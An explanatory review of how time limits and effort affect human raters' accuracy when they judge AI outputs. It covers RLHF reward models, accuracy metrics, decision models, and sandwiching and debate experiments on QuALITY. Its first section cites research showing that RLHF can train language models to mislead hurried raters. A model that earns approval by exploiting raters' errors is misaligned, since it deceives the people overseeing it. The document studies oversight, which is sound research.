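# Time limits, effort and the speed–accuracy trade-off in human evaluation of AI outputs

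## What a human judgment of AI output costs, and how its accuracy is measured

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people read, test or compare what an AI model produces and record a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train models and to measure how good a model is. Each verdict takes time and attention from a rater, the person who gives it, and usually costs money. Because budgets are limited, developers have to choose between many quick judgments and fewer slow ones. Faster decisions tend to contain more errors, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off.

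Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters a typical evaluation task. They hired native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to check a language model's answers to reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. One question is about the drawback an essay's author sees in the current role of emotion in politics, and it has two possible answers. The model picked the answer that emotion lets people, men especially, avoid confronting their anxieties, and its written defense mentions a party leader who wept during a conference speech. The rater sees the essay on the same screen and has three minutes to decide which answer is right, choose one of five confidence levels, give a reason and submit.

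The weeping comes in the essay's opening lines, so the rater can confirm that detail in seconds. To check whether the author draws the model's conclusion from it, the rater needs the rest of the text. Passages in the dataset average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) say such a passage ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A rater with three minutes has to skim, search for key words or rely on the model's argument.

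Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, or between $30 and $60 an hour at twenty verdicts an hour. At the same hourly rate, a verdict based on a full reading would cost roughly five to ten times as much, unless the judge answered several questions from one reading.

### How judgments train and score models

The best-known method of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process from instruction tuning, in which a model learns to respond to requests, through reward model training and later stages. Raters mostly compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a core reason why such data works so well.

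Developers use the choices to train the reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the usual formulation, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a predicted 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a two-point lead for A raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then uses the reward model to score far more answers than people could read, and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

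This process discards almost all information about how a judgment was made. Some rating screens offer eight degrees of preference, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce them to a choice of A or B before they train the reward model. A choice that took ten seconds then counts as much as one that took ten minutes.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and what score the training procedure gives it. Rater approval stands in for correctness because untimed experts cost too much to use at scale. The reward model stands in for the raters because consulting them at every training step would also cost too much. If many raters make the same error, such as approving of answers that sound confident, the reward model can learn it, and training can then reward the language model for answers that raters wrongly accept.

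Comparisons are also used to score finished models. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt, look at answers from two models and vote for one or for a tie. A careless vote distorts the ranking and can affect how a model behaves, because developers train on such votes too. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from the site.

This kind of data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Many new teams avoid this expense by using feedback from AI models. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can build preference data without raters. Nobody outside the developers knows the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models, but human judgment remains part of the process. In its 2026 system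 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the jobs it pays workers to do.

### Accuracy, false positives and agreement

Researchers score a rater against a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. For each QuALITY question, three to five readers without a time limit supplied the gold label. Wen and colleagues also ran a programming task, in which a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. Developers sometimes mix gold items, whose answers they already know, into paid work to monitor raters.

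*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes gold labels as a proxy, often an expert's verdict on a subset of the items, for a true value that may be unknown or disputed. It also points out that anyone who had the true answer to every item would not need raters. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a sample and assume that it carries over to the rest. In experiments on time limits, the gold label often comes from people who had longer, so a hurried reader's accuracy is the rate at which that reader reaches the same verdict as unhurried readers. This standard is sensible for a question about a short story, but weaker where unhurried readers disagree.

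Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. If a share p of the outputs is correct, then

accuracy = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use a simple case to show why accuracy alone can mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything without reading it scores 90%, but has a false positive rate of 100%. Suppose a second rater reads carefully, rejecting 10% of the correct outputs and accepting 40% of the wrong ones. This rater scores 87%, lower than the rater who reads nothing. If half the outputs were wrong, the careful rater would score 75% and the first rater 50%.

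Accuracy figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the share of wrong outputs is similar. To address this, Zhu and colleagues average accuracy over four equally weighted groups of items, defined by whether the model's answer is correct and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the model's explanation. Catching errors then counts as much as confirming correct answers. For supervision, the false positive rate is usually more informative, because checking is meant to stop wrong outputs from getting through.

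Many projects have no gold labels, so they report agreement, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Agreement is easy to calculate, but some of it is due to chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. The two random raters would have a kappa of about zero.

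Even after this correction, raters can agree and still be wrong. They may share a misreading or a flawed assumption, as Harvey and colleagues stress, or misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A short time limit could also cause shared errors. If three raters each have time to read only the first page, and the decisive sentence is on the last, they may all give the same wrong answer.

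Raters can also disagree often and still supply good information. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two raters will agree on only 68% of yes-or-no items, but a majority vote of three will be right on about 90%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, call the standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality set of labels.

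Some comparisons cannot have a gold label. Lambert observes that the preferred answer in a pair is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. When the choice depends on taste, a rater who disagrees with the others has not necessarily made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labeling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the person labeling. More time could plausibly reduce error, but it should help much less with vague instructions, items that nobody could label, or real differences in what people value. Most evidence on time and accuracy comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it applies less directly to judgments of style or helpfulness.

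### Time limit, judging time, effort and pay

A time limit is the longest a rater may spend on an item, and judging time is how long the rater actually spends. Effort is the attention and work the rater puts in. Pay is what the rater earns. Each can change while the others stay the same.

A rater in the reading task might settle each question in two minutes. If the researchers raise the limit from three minutes to ten, she may still submit after two, so only the limit has changed. If her phone rings halfway through an item, her judging time may rise to two minutes and fifty seconds without any more reading. She might check every claim in the model's argument against the essay on one item, then just reread the argument while distracted on the next. Both items take two minutes and look identical in a log of times, though she put much more effort into the first. And if she is already trying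 as hard as she can, doubling the payment for a correct answer won't change her work.

In practice, the four influence one another. A tight limit caps judging time, and a piece rate, a fixed payment per item, rewards finishing sooner. Effort is the hardest to observe because researchers can measure it only indirectly. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues recorded how long raters spent, how many tests they wrote per program, and how much those tests differed from one another. For the reading task, they had only the time spent.

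Zhu and colleagues tracked all four in one study, in which university students judged whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. The screen showed a warning after three minutes and submitted the item automatically after four. The software logged how many seconds each student took and whether time ran out. To check effort, the researchers included an item with an obvious error, which any student who read it should have marked as incorrect, and recorded events such as switching browser tabs. Students earned a base payment of 60 yuan and up to 100 yuan, depending mainly on their accuracy. The researchers could also reduce the pay of students who answered too fast, which gave students a reason to take longer.

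### Sandwiching

A rater's limits matter more when the model knows more than the rater does. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. It is hard to study because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked without knowing whether the model's answers are right.

In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, credits Irving and Askell with anticipating the idea in 2019. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any means except using the experts' help or anything the experts have already written. The experts only score the result at the end.

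Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with an example from Cotra. A language model has absorbed a lot of medical research, but also a lot of outdated or false writing on medicine. People with no medical training try to make it give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Clinicians would then check how well this worked. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human expert, except that clinicians can still catch their mistakes.

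In the full version, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare this model with one trained under their own supervision. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle, aiming to find a method that works on the first attempt, when no expert is available to correct it.

Bowman and colleagues simplify this in two ways. Their participants only converse with the model and do not retrain it, and gold labels from an existing dataset replace the experts. Using existing labels makes experiments much cheaper, but without experts, researchers cannot as easily measure how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

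The gap between the non-experts and the model can come from a lack of knowledge, but researchers can also create it with a time limit too short for reading the source text. The two are not quite equivalent, because more time would let a hurried reader do the task but might not be enough for a reader who lacks the knowledge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the basic design. A user who may lack software expertise directs a model that writes requirements for a software product, and the aim is to reach the quality that expert supervision would achieve.

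### What each kind of evidence can answer

Mathematical models of decision-making describe how accuracy changes with time, including whether it levels off and how high, but researchers have to estimate the models' parameters from data. An experiment with one fixed time limit can show whether some form of assistance helps hurried raters, but not how much a longer limit would have helped them. To find that out, researchers need to vary the time or the stakes, preferably at random.

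Patent offices and hospitals provide natural experiments, in which the time available to professional examiners changes for reasons outside the researchers' control. The examiners are skilled and their decisions have real consequences, but they are not judging AI output. Studies of pay can show whether money changes how long raters work, how hard they try and how often they are right, each of which may change without the others.

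Records of raters' activity show how long judgments take in ordinary work and can help identify raters who are not reading. They are weaker evidence on whether extra time improves accuracy, because hard items take longer and also produce more errors. Slow judgments can therefore look less accurate than fast ones even when the extra time helped. Response times may also indicate how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Budget calculations can help in choosing between more raters, more minutes per rater and fewer items, but they depend on the accuracy estimates used in them.

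## Models of how accuracy grows with time

A developer deciding how long raters should spend on an item needs to know how much accuracy each extra minute adds. Psychologists have studied a version of this question since 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found an orderly relation between their accuracy and the time they took. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the mathematical models that followed. Most of these models describe decisions that take about a second. They explain why extra time helps and why the benefit runs out, but a reading task that lasts minutes also needs a model of how much of the text a rater reads.

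### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model grew out of a method for inspecting goods that Abraham Wald and others developed during the Second World War. An inspector tests one unit at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. The diffusion model replaces the separate units with a continuous stream of noisy evidence.

A person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of evidence, x, which starts at zero. Evidence for the right answer raises the total and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. In a very short time dt, the total changes by

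dx = v dt + s dW.

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches +a first and the wrong one if noise carries it to −a first. Drift is high for easy items and able raters, and careful raters have thresholds far from zero.

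If either answer is equally likely at the start, a total of x makes the answer it favors exp(2vx/s²) times as likely as the other. A person who stops at a threshold therefore always stops at the same odds, exp(2va/s²) to 1, which gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²)).

The average time follows from this. The total finishes at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its average finishing point is a(2P − 1), or a × tanh(va/s²). Since it climbs at an average rate of v,

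mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²).

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gives both formulas in slightly different notation. With v = s = 1 and time in arbitrary units, a threshold of 0.5 gives 73% accuracy in an average of 0.23 units. Raising the threshold to 1 gives 88% in 0.76 units, and raising it to 2 gives 98% in 1.93. The second increase adds fewer percentage points than the first (10 compared with 15) but more than twice as much time.

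### Choosing when to stop and stopping at a deadline

Suppose instead that the experimenter decides when the person must answer. There are no thresholds, and the person picks whichever answer the total favors at that moment. After time t the total has a mean of vt and a standard deviation of s√t, so

P(correct) = Φ(v√t/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only to its square root, so four times as long makes the evidence twice as clear.

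The two ways of stopping give different accuracy for the same average time:

| Average time | Accuracy if the person chooses when to stop | Accuracy if everyone must answer at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 73% | 68% |
| 0.76 | 88% | 81% |
| 1.93 | 98% | 92% |

To reach 98% with an imposed stop, the person would need about 4.4 units on every item. People who choose when to stop do better because they finish quickly when the evidence strongly favors one answer and spend more time on items where it stays evenly balanced. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

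A time limit on a rating task falls between these two cases, since raters can submit early but cannot go past the limit. If a rater usually finishes in two minutes, a three-minute limit doesn't change most verdicts. It affects the items on which the evidence is still balanced after three minutes, and a rater forced to answer those is close to guessing. A limit can therefore lower average accuracy only slightly while greatly reducing accuracy on the hardest items.

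### Why unlimited time may not give perfect accuracy

In both formulas accuracy approaches 100% as time grows, provided every item has the same positive drift. Real items vary. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, let the drift differ from one trial to the next, following a normal distribution with mean v and standard deviation η. The variance of the total after time t is then s²t + η²t², and accuracy at an imposed stop becomes

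P(correct) = Φ(v√t / √(s² + η²t)).

As t grows, accuracy approaches an asymptote of Φ(v/η). With v = s = η = 1, accuracy is 76% after one unit of time, 81% after four and 83% after sixteen, and it never exceeds about 84%. Without the variation (η = 0), it would reach 98% after four units.

The missing 16% are items with a negative drift, meaning that the evidence the person collects points to the wrong answer. More time makes the person more certain of that answer. In a reading task, such an item could be a question that depends on irony the rater doesn't catch, or one where the model's argument has led the rater to misread the relevant passage. Working more slowly doesn't help if the rater keeps collecting the same kind of evidence, but different evidence might, for example from a colleague who knows the subject.

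### Wickelgren's curve

The diffusion model starts from a theory of how people decide. Wickelgren's curve, which dates from 1977, only describes the result:

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart, in units of the noise. A d′ of zero means the person performs at chance. For a rater who accepts or rejects single answers with no bias toward either, accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

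The curve has three parts. The person performs at chance for a dead time δ, before any useful information arrives. Performance then rises toward the asymptote λ at a rate β, quickly at first and then more slowly. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, which fits the curve to judgments of Mandarin sentences, treats dead time and rate together as the speed of the process and the asymptote as its final accuracy.

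Researchers usually trace the curve by controlling when people answer. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes a procedure in which participants wait for a tone and then have at most 300 milliseconds to respond. The researchers move the tone earlier or later to measure accuracy at a series of times.

Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, applied the method to spoken sentences. Participants judged whether each sentence was acceptable, like "The book ripped", or unacceptable, like "The book laughed". In the longer versions, up to eight words separated the noun from its verb. Participants responded repeatedly to each sentence, prompted by 15 tones 350 milliseconds apart. Poor readers were less accurate overall than skilled readers and slower to retrieve the noun from memory. An ordinary reaction-time test could not have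 separated these two deficits, because a long response time can come from slow retrieval, weak memory or caution.

Other groups differ in only one part of the curve. Heitz and Engle asked people with high and low working memory capacity to name the middle letter in a string, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder strings, the two groups started at the same point and appeared to reach the same final accuracy, but the low-capacity group's accuracy rose more slowly. Alcohol also flattens the rise in accuracy, and larger doses flatten it more.

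A longer time limit changes none of the three parts. It moves raters further along the same curve, which helps a lot if they are on the steep section and hardly at all if they are near the top. Training and better information can change the curve itself. Take a rater with a dead time of one minute, a rate of 0.5 per minute and an asymptote of d′ = 2. These values are invented, but they show how differently the three improvements behave:

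| | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 74% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| No dead time | 78% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Double the rate | 81% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Asymptote of 3 instead of 2 | 83% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Practice with the rating screen and the instructions should mostly shorten the dead time. Practice in checking, such as learning where programs tend to fail, should raise the rate. Both help hurried raters but make little difference to unhurried ones. Raising the asymptote requires knowledge or evidence that more time with the same material would not supply. Raters can get this from training in the subject or from a source text they did not have before.

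In a sandwiching experiment, a short time limit stops people early on an accuracy curve that may have a high asymptote, while a lack of expertise lowers the asymptote itself. Two groups can therefore both score 74%, one because it had too little time and the other because it lacked expertise.

### How careful should a person be?

Neither model determines how high a person should set the threshold. One standard is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. If D is the delay between items, T₀ the time for seeing the item and pressing a key, and Dp an extra delay after an error, then

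reward rate = P(correct) / (mean decision time + T₀ + D + P(error) × Dp).

A very low threshold wastes items on errors and a very high one wastes time. Bogacz and colleagues proved that exactly one threshold in between maximizes the rate. With v = s = 1, it is the value of a that satisfies

exp(2a) − 1 = 2(D + Dp + T₀ − a).

The best threshold is about 0.65 if the delays add up to 2 units, which gives 79% accuracy, and about 1.45 if they add up to 10, which gives 95%. When each item involves a long fixed delay, such as the time needed to open a long document and read the instructions, it is worth taking more care over the verdict.

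Setting the threshold above its best value lowers the reward rate only slightly. With delays of 2 units and no extra delay after errors, the best threshold is 0.65, which gives 79% accuracy. A threshold of 1 gives 88% accuracy and lowers the reward rate by about 4%. The reward rate is also a lenient standard for rating work, because it counts an error only as a missed reward. If each error instead cancels out one correct answer, accuracy at the best threshold in this example rises from 79% to 91%.

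People who maximize the reward rate deliberate longest, relative to the delays, on items of middling difficulty, where they err about 18% of the time. They answer very easy items quickly and accurately, and they guess at once on extremely hard ones because more time would gain them almost nothing. A developer who wants hard outputs checked properly therefore can't count on raters who maximize correct answers per hour.

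Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested whether people follow the theory. In one of their two experiments, twenty adults, mostly Princeton students, judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They earned one cent per correct answer, and the top earner won a further $100. Each block lasted seven minutes, so slow participants got fewer chances to earn. As the theory predicts, participants were slower and made fewer errors when the delay between items was longer. On average, though, they were slower and more accurate than they would have been with the best threshold. The 30–50% who earned the most fitted all the predictions, but selecting participants by earnings weakens this support for the theory, because people who set their thresholds well earn more.

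Heitz cites this study as evidence that people closely match the best threshold, but later results are less favorable. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, ran three online experiments with similar moving dots and analyzed data from 341 students. Some groups had a fixed time per block and others a fixed number of items, and some were told to earn as many points as possible per minute. Every group was too cautious, though all moved closer to the best threshold with practice. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the extra delay after errors, which made faster answers more rewarding, and participants ended up even further from the best threshold. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people in earlier studies may have come close to the best threshold only because the task happened to reward their usual level of caution.

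These participants had little to gain from finishing early, and each judgment took them about a second. Their caution does not show that a paid rater will be careful with a long text, where another ten minutes of reading is tedious and costs the rater money.

### From seconds to minutes

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. They exclude reasoning tasks, which may involve several stages. Judging an AI's answer about a long story takes minutes and involves many stages. The rater reads the question, follows the AI's argument, looks for the relevant passage and compares it with the argument.

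Dots on a screen also supply a steady stream of weak evidence, whereas a story can supply none for ten pages and then settle the question in one sentence. A drift rate fitted to judgments of a story would average over long stretches with no progress and a few sudden jumps.

The idea of sampling until the evidence is strong enough also holds in slower tasks. In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, Becker had people draw cards one at a time, each printed with a letter. They drew as many as they wanted before deciding which mixture of letters the cards came from, for instance twice as many Ps as Qs or equal numbers. Their choices roughly followed Wald's predictions. However, the source of evidence was still simple, and every card was equally easy to read.

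Wickelgren's curve involves no assumptions about how people reach a decision, so researchers could fit it to times measured in minutes. They would need to test at least three time limits, which Heitz gives as the minimum for describing a trade-off mathematically, and five to eight are common. An experiment with one limit yields a single point, which could lie on a curve that rises slowly to a high asymptote or on one that rises quickly to a low asymptote.

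### A coverage model for reading tasks

For a long text, a simpler model may be more useful. Assume that one passage holds the answer to each question, that the passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and that a rater who reads it answers correctly. A rater who hasn't reached it guesses. With a reading speed of w words a minute, a text of L words and k answer options,

share read, c = wt/L (up to a maximum of 1), and

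P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/k.

A typical adult reads English silently at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 5,000-word story takes 21 minutes, which is within the 15 to 30 minutes that Bowman and colleagues give for a QuALITY passage. A rater would read 24% of the story in five minutes. For four-option questions, the model then predicts an accuracy of 24% plus a quarter of the remaining 76%, or 43%.

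In the coverage model, accuracy rises linearly, by about 3.6 percentage points a minute, until the rater finishes the story. In the diffusion model and on Wickelgren's curve, the early minutes add the most accuracy. If the coverage model is roughly right, the fifteenth minute of reading adds as much as the second, and a developer who stops raters early because they expect diminishing returns is making a mistake.

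In one experiment with QuALITY questions and a five-minute limit, people answered 48.6% correctly, about six points more than the model predicts. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have had to know 31% of the answers to reach that score, rather than the 24% the model predicts. Keyword search could explain the difference, because a rater can search for a name from the question and go straight to a likely passage instead of reading from the first page. Raters would need to find answers this way for only about one in ten of the questions they couldn't have answered by reading alone.

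The same score has other explanations. If raters could rule out one implausible option whenever they guessed, the model would predict 49% without any search. A text of 5,000 tokens also has fewer than 5,000 words, and if it has 4,000, the prediction rises to 47%. But many questions depend on more than one passage. If a question needs two passages in unrelated places, a rater who has read 24% of the text has seen both only about 6% of the time, and the prediction falls to 29%. Search would then have to explain much more of the score. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record which parts of the text raters looked at.

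Search works when the question and the decisive sentence share a distinctive word, but it does little for a question about a narrator's motives or an author's overall view. A model that supplies an argument with quotations also directs the rater to passages. But the model chooses which ones, so the rater can confirm every quotation without seeing a paragraph that undercuts the argument.

The coverage model assumes that people either know an answer or guess, much as Ollman proposed in 1966 that hurried people mix pure guesses with slow, controlled answers. Heitz reports that Swensson tested Ollman's proposal with rectangles of similar length and found that, on hard comparisons, accuracy still varied with time after he excluded the likely guesses. Readers can also use partial evidence, since half a story can make one option look more likely without settling the question. The coverage model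 leaves this out, and it also assumes that people who read everything never make mistakes.

### Why slow raters are not always more accurate

All these models describe how a person's accuracy on an item would change if that same person spent more or less time on it. But project managers usually have logs in which different raters spent different amounts of time on different items. Such a log can show no trade-off, or a reversed one, even if every rater in it would be less accurate when hurried.

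Differences in ability alone can make slower raters less accurate. In the diffusion model with s = 1, a strong rater with a drift of 2 and a threshold of 1 is right 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units on average. A weaker rater with a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5 is right 82% of the time and takes 1.9 units. Hurrying would make the weaker rater even less accurate. If that rater cut the threshold to 0.5, the average time would fall to 0.24 units and accuracy to 62%. For this reason, *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against using either speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

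The same difficulty arises in surveys, even without a time limit. A respondent who knows the answer to a factual question can give it at once, while one who doesn't may think for a minute and still get it wrong.

Comparing fast and slow judgments by the same rater controls for the rater's ability but not for the difficulty of the items. Ratcliff and McKoon had 15 students judge the direction of moving dots. When half the dots moved together, students were right 94% of the time and took about 550 milliseconds. When only 5% did, accuracy fell to 58% and the average time rose to about 660 milliseconds. Ratcliff and McKoon also give an example in which people answer easier items in 400 milliseconds with 5% errors, and harder items in 600 milliseconds with 20% errors. Right and wrong answers are equally fast within each kind of item. When the two kinds are pooled, however, wrong answers average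 560 milliseconds and right ones about 490, because most errors come from the harder items.

Heitz uses simulated data to show how misleading ordinary variation in response time can be. He set accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90% for three deadlines, which built in a large trade-off between deadlines. Within each deadline, the relation between time and accuracy depended only on whether he had set errors to be faster or slower than correct answers. Accuracy rose with time if errors were slightly faster, stayed flat if they were equally fast and fell if they were slower. A log of rating times can have any of these patterns, whatever the effect of giving raters more time.

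## Experiments that use a time limit to stand in for a less capable overseer

Researchers who study the supervision of very capable models often set time limits mainly to restrict what raters know, rather than to save money. A sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who know less than the model, and a time limit can put ordinary readers in that position. For example, anyone who reads a 5,000-word story carefully can answer questions about it, so unhurried readers can supply the gold label. A rater with only a few minutes has to depend on a model that has processed the whole text.

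The design works only if hurried readers fail on questions that unhurried readers get right. Most of these experiments use the QuALITY dataset, for which this difference was measured on every question.

### How QuALITY separates hurried from unhurried readers

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories. The question writers read the whole text first and earned a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right.

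Hurried readers saw the question and its options before the text. They then pressed a button and had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for key words. The text then disappeared, and they had five seconds to answer. Five people answered each question this way, and most of the five were wrong on 49.9% of the questions. Pang and colleagues label these questions hard. To estimate what people can do with enough time, they had three new readers answer 367 questions without a time limit. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of these questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

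Even so, hurried readers answered about half the questions correctly in 45 seconds. This estimate comes from their pay, which averaged $1.03 for a set of ten at 20 cents per correct answer, and it includes one easier gold item in each set. At an ordinary reading speed, 40 seconds covers about 3% of a story, for which the coverage model would predict only 27% accuracy. Key-word search and implausible wrong options probably explain most of the difference. Hard questions do not need much more of the text than easy ones. Unhurried readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the passage, compared with 22% of the easy ones. Some questions may be hard mainly because a reader can't find the answer by searching.

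Unhurried readers also took less time than the label suggests. They spent 50 to 60 minutes reading a passage and answering 20 questions about it, along with three follow-up questions on each, which is at most three minutes per question. Hurried readers took a little over a minute per question, including the time to read it. Unhurried readers took two to three times as long, but they read one passage thoroughly instead of skimming many. A three-minute limit rules out thorough reading only because each question comes with a new text.

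### Debates judged in 90 seconds and in five minutes

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for supervising models more capable than the judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested a simple version of debate on QuALITY questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Fourteen writers read the stories and argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the story and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Some judges saw only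 the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

Judges were more accurate when they were given quotations, but adding arguments to the quotations did not help further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In every condition, judges did worst when the wrong option was one that had tempted only unhurried readers, so part of the difficulty was probably unrelated to time.

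Most judges did not use the full 90 seconds. The median judge submitted after 69 seconds with the story alone and after 54 to 57 seconds in the other conditions. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, but differences in ability between judges could hide a benefit from extra time.

A pilot gives slightly more direct evidence, because Parrish and colleagues changed the time limit between rounds. The first round allowed 60 seconds. Several judges who saw arguments complained that they had too little time to read them, so half the questions in the next round allowed 90 seconds. In the last round, half the questions allowed 90 seconds and half allowed 120.

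In their discussion, the researchers write that the limit made virtually no difference and that judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, however, they report a very small increase in accuracy from 60 to 90 seconds, and say that the increase with longer limits was clearest when judges had only the story. Both accounts describe small differences, and they are compatible if accuracy peaked at 90 seconds, or if the extra time from 90 to 120 seconds made judges with only the story more accurate and the others less accurate. No round tested both 60 and 120 seconds, so any difference between those limits could also reflect the judges' practice and the feedback writers received between rounds.

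The coverage model also predicts small differences. In an extra minute, a reader can cover about 5% of a 5,000-word story, which would raise accuracy on a two-option question by about 2.4 percentage points. The pilot could easily have missed a gain of that size, and it provides little evidence about the effect of ten or twenty more minutes.

The same group set its next limit more systematically. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round in which writers attacked the original arguments. In a pilot, 32 judges gave two answers without the story and without a time limit, one before and one after the counter-arguments. They then had up to five minutes with the story before a final answer. The researchers kept the 16 most accurate judges and measured how long they had taken:

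| Judgment in the pilot | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening material | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| After the counter-arguments | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| With the story | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

The upper quartiles for the opening material and the story add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers allowed five minutes per judgment in the main study. A quarter of these judges had taken more than 101 seconds before they saw the story. In the earlier study, 90 seconds for everything must have been tight for anyone who tried to read it all.

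Arguments still did not help when judges had more time. After reading the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When Parrish and colleagues rewarded abstaining more generously, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Lack of time to read the arguments therefore can't be the whole reason debate failed in the 90-second study.

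### Talking to a model for five minutes

Bowman and colleagues also gave participants five minutes per QuALITY question, but replaced the written arguments with a model they could question. They ran the same experiment without a time limit on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many specialized subjects, where participants lacked knowledge rather than time. Four people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it.

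| | QuALITY, five-minute limit | MMLU, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Vote of four people alone | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Unhurried readers or experts (published estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Practice can't explain the gain, because participants did the unassisted questions last. On QuALITY, participants found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer, or to search the story for a distinctive term from the model's reply. They found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to make things up.

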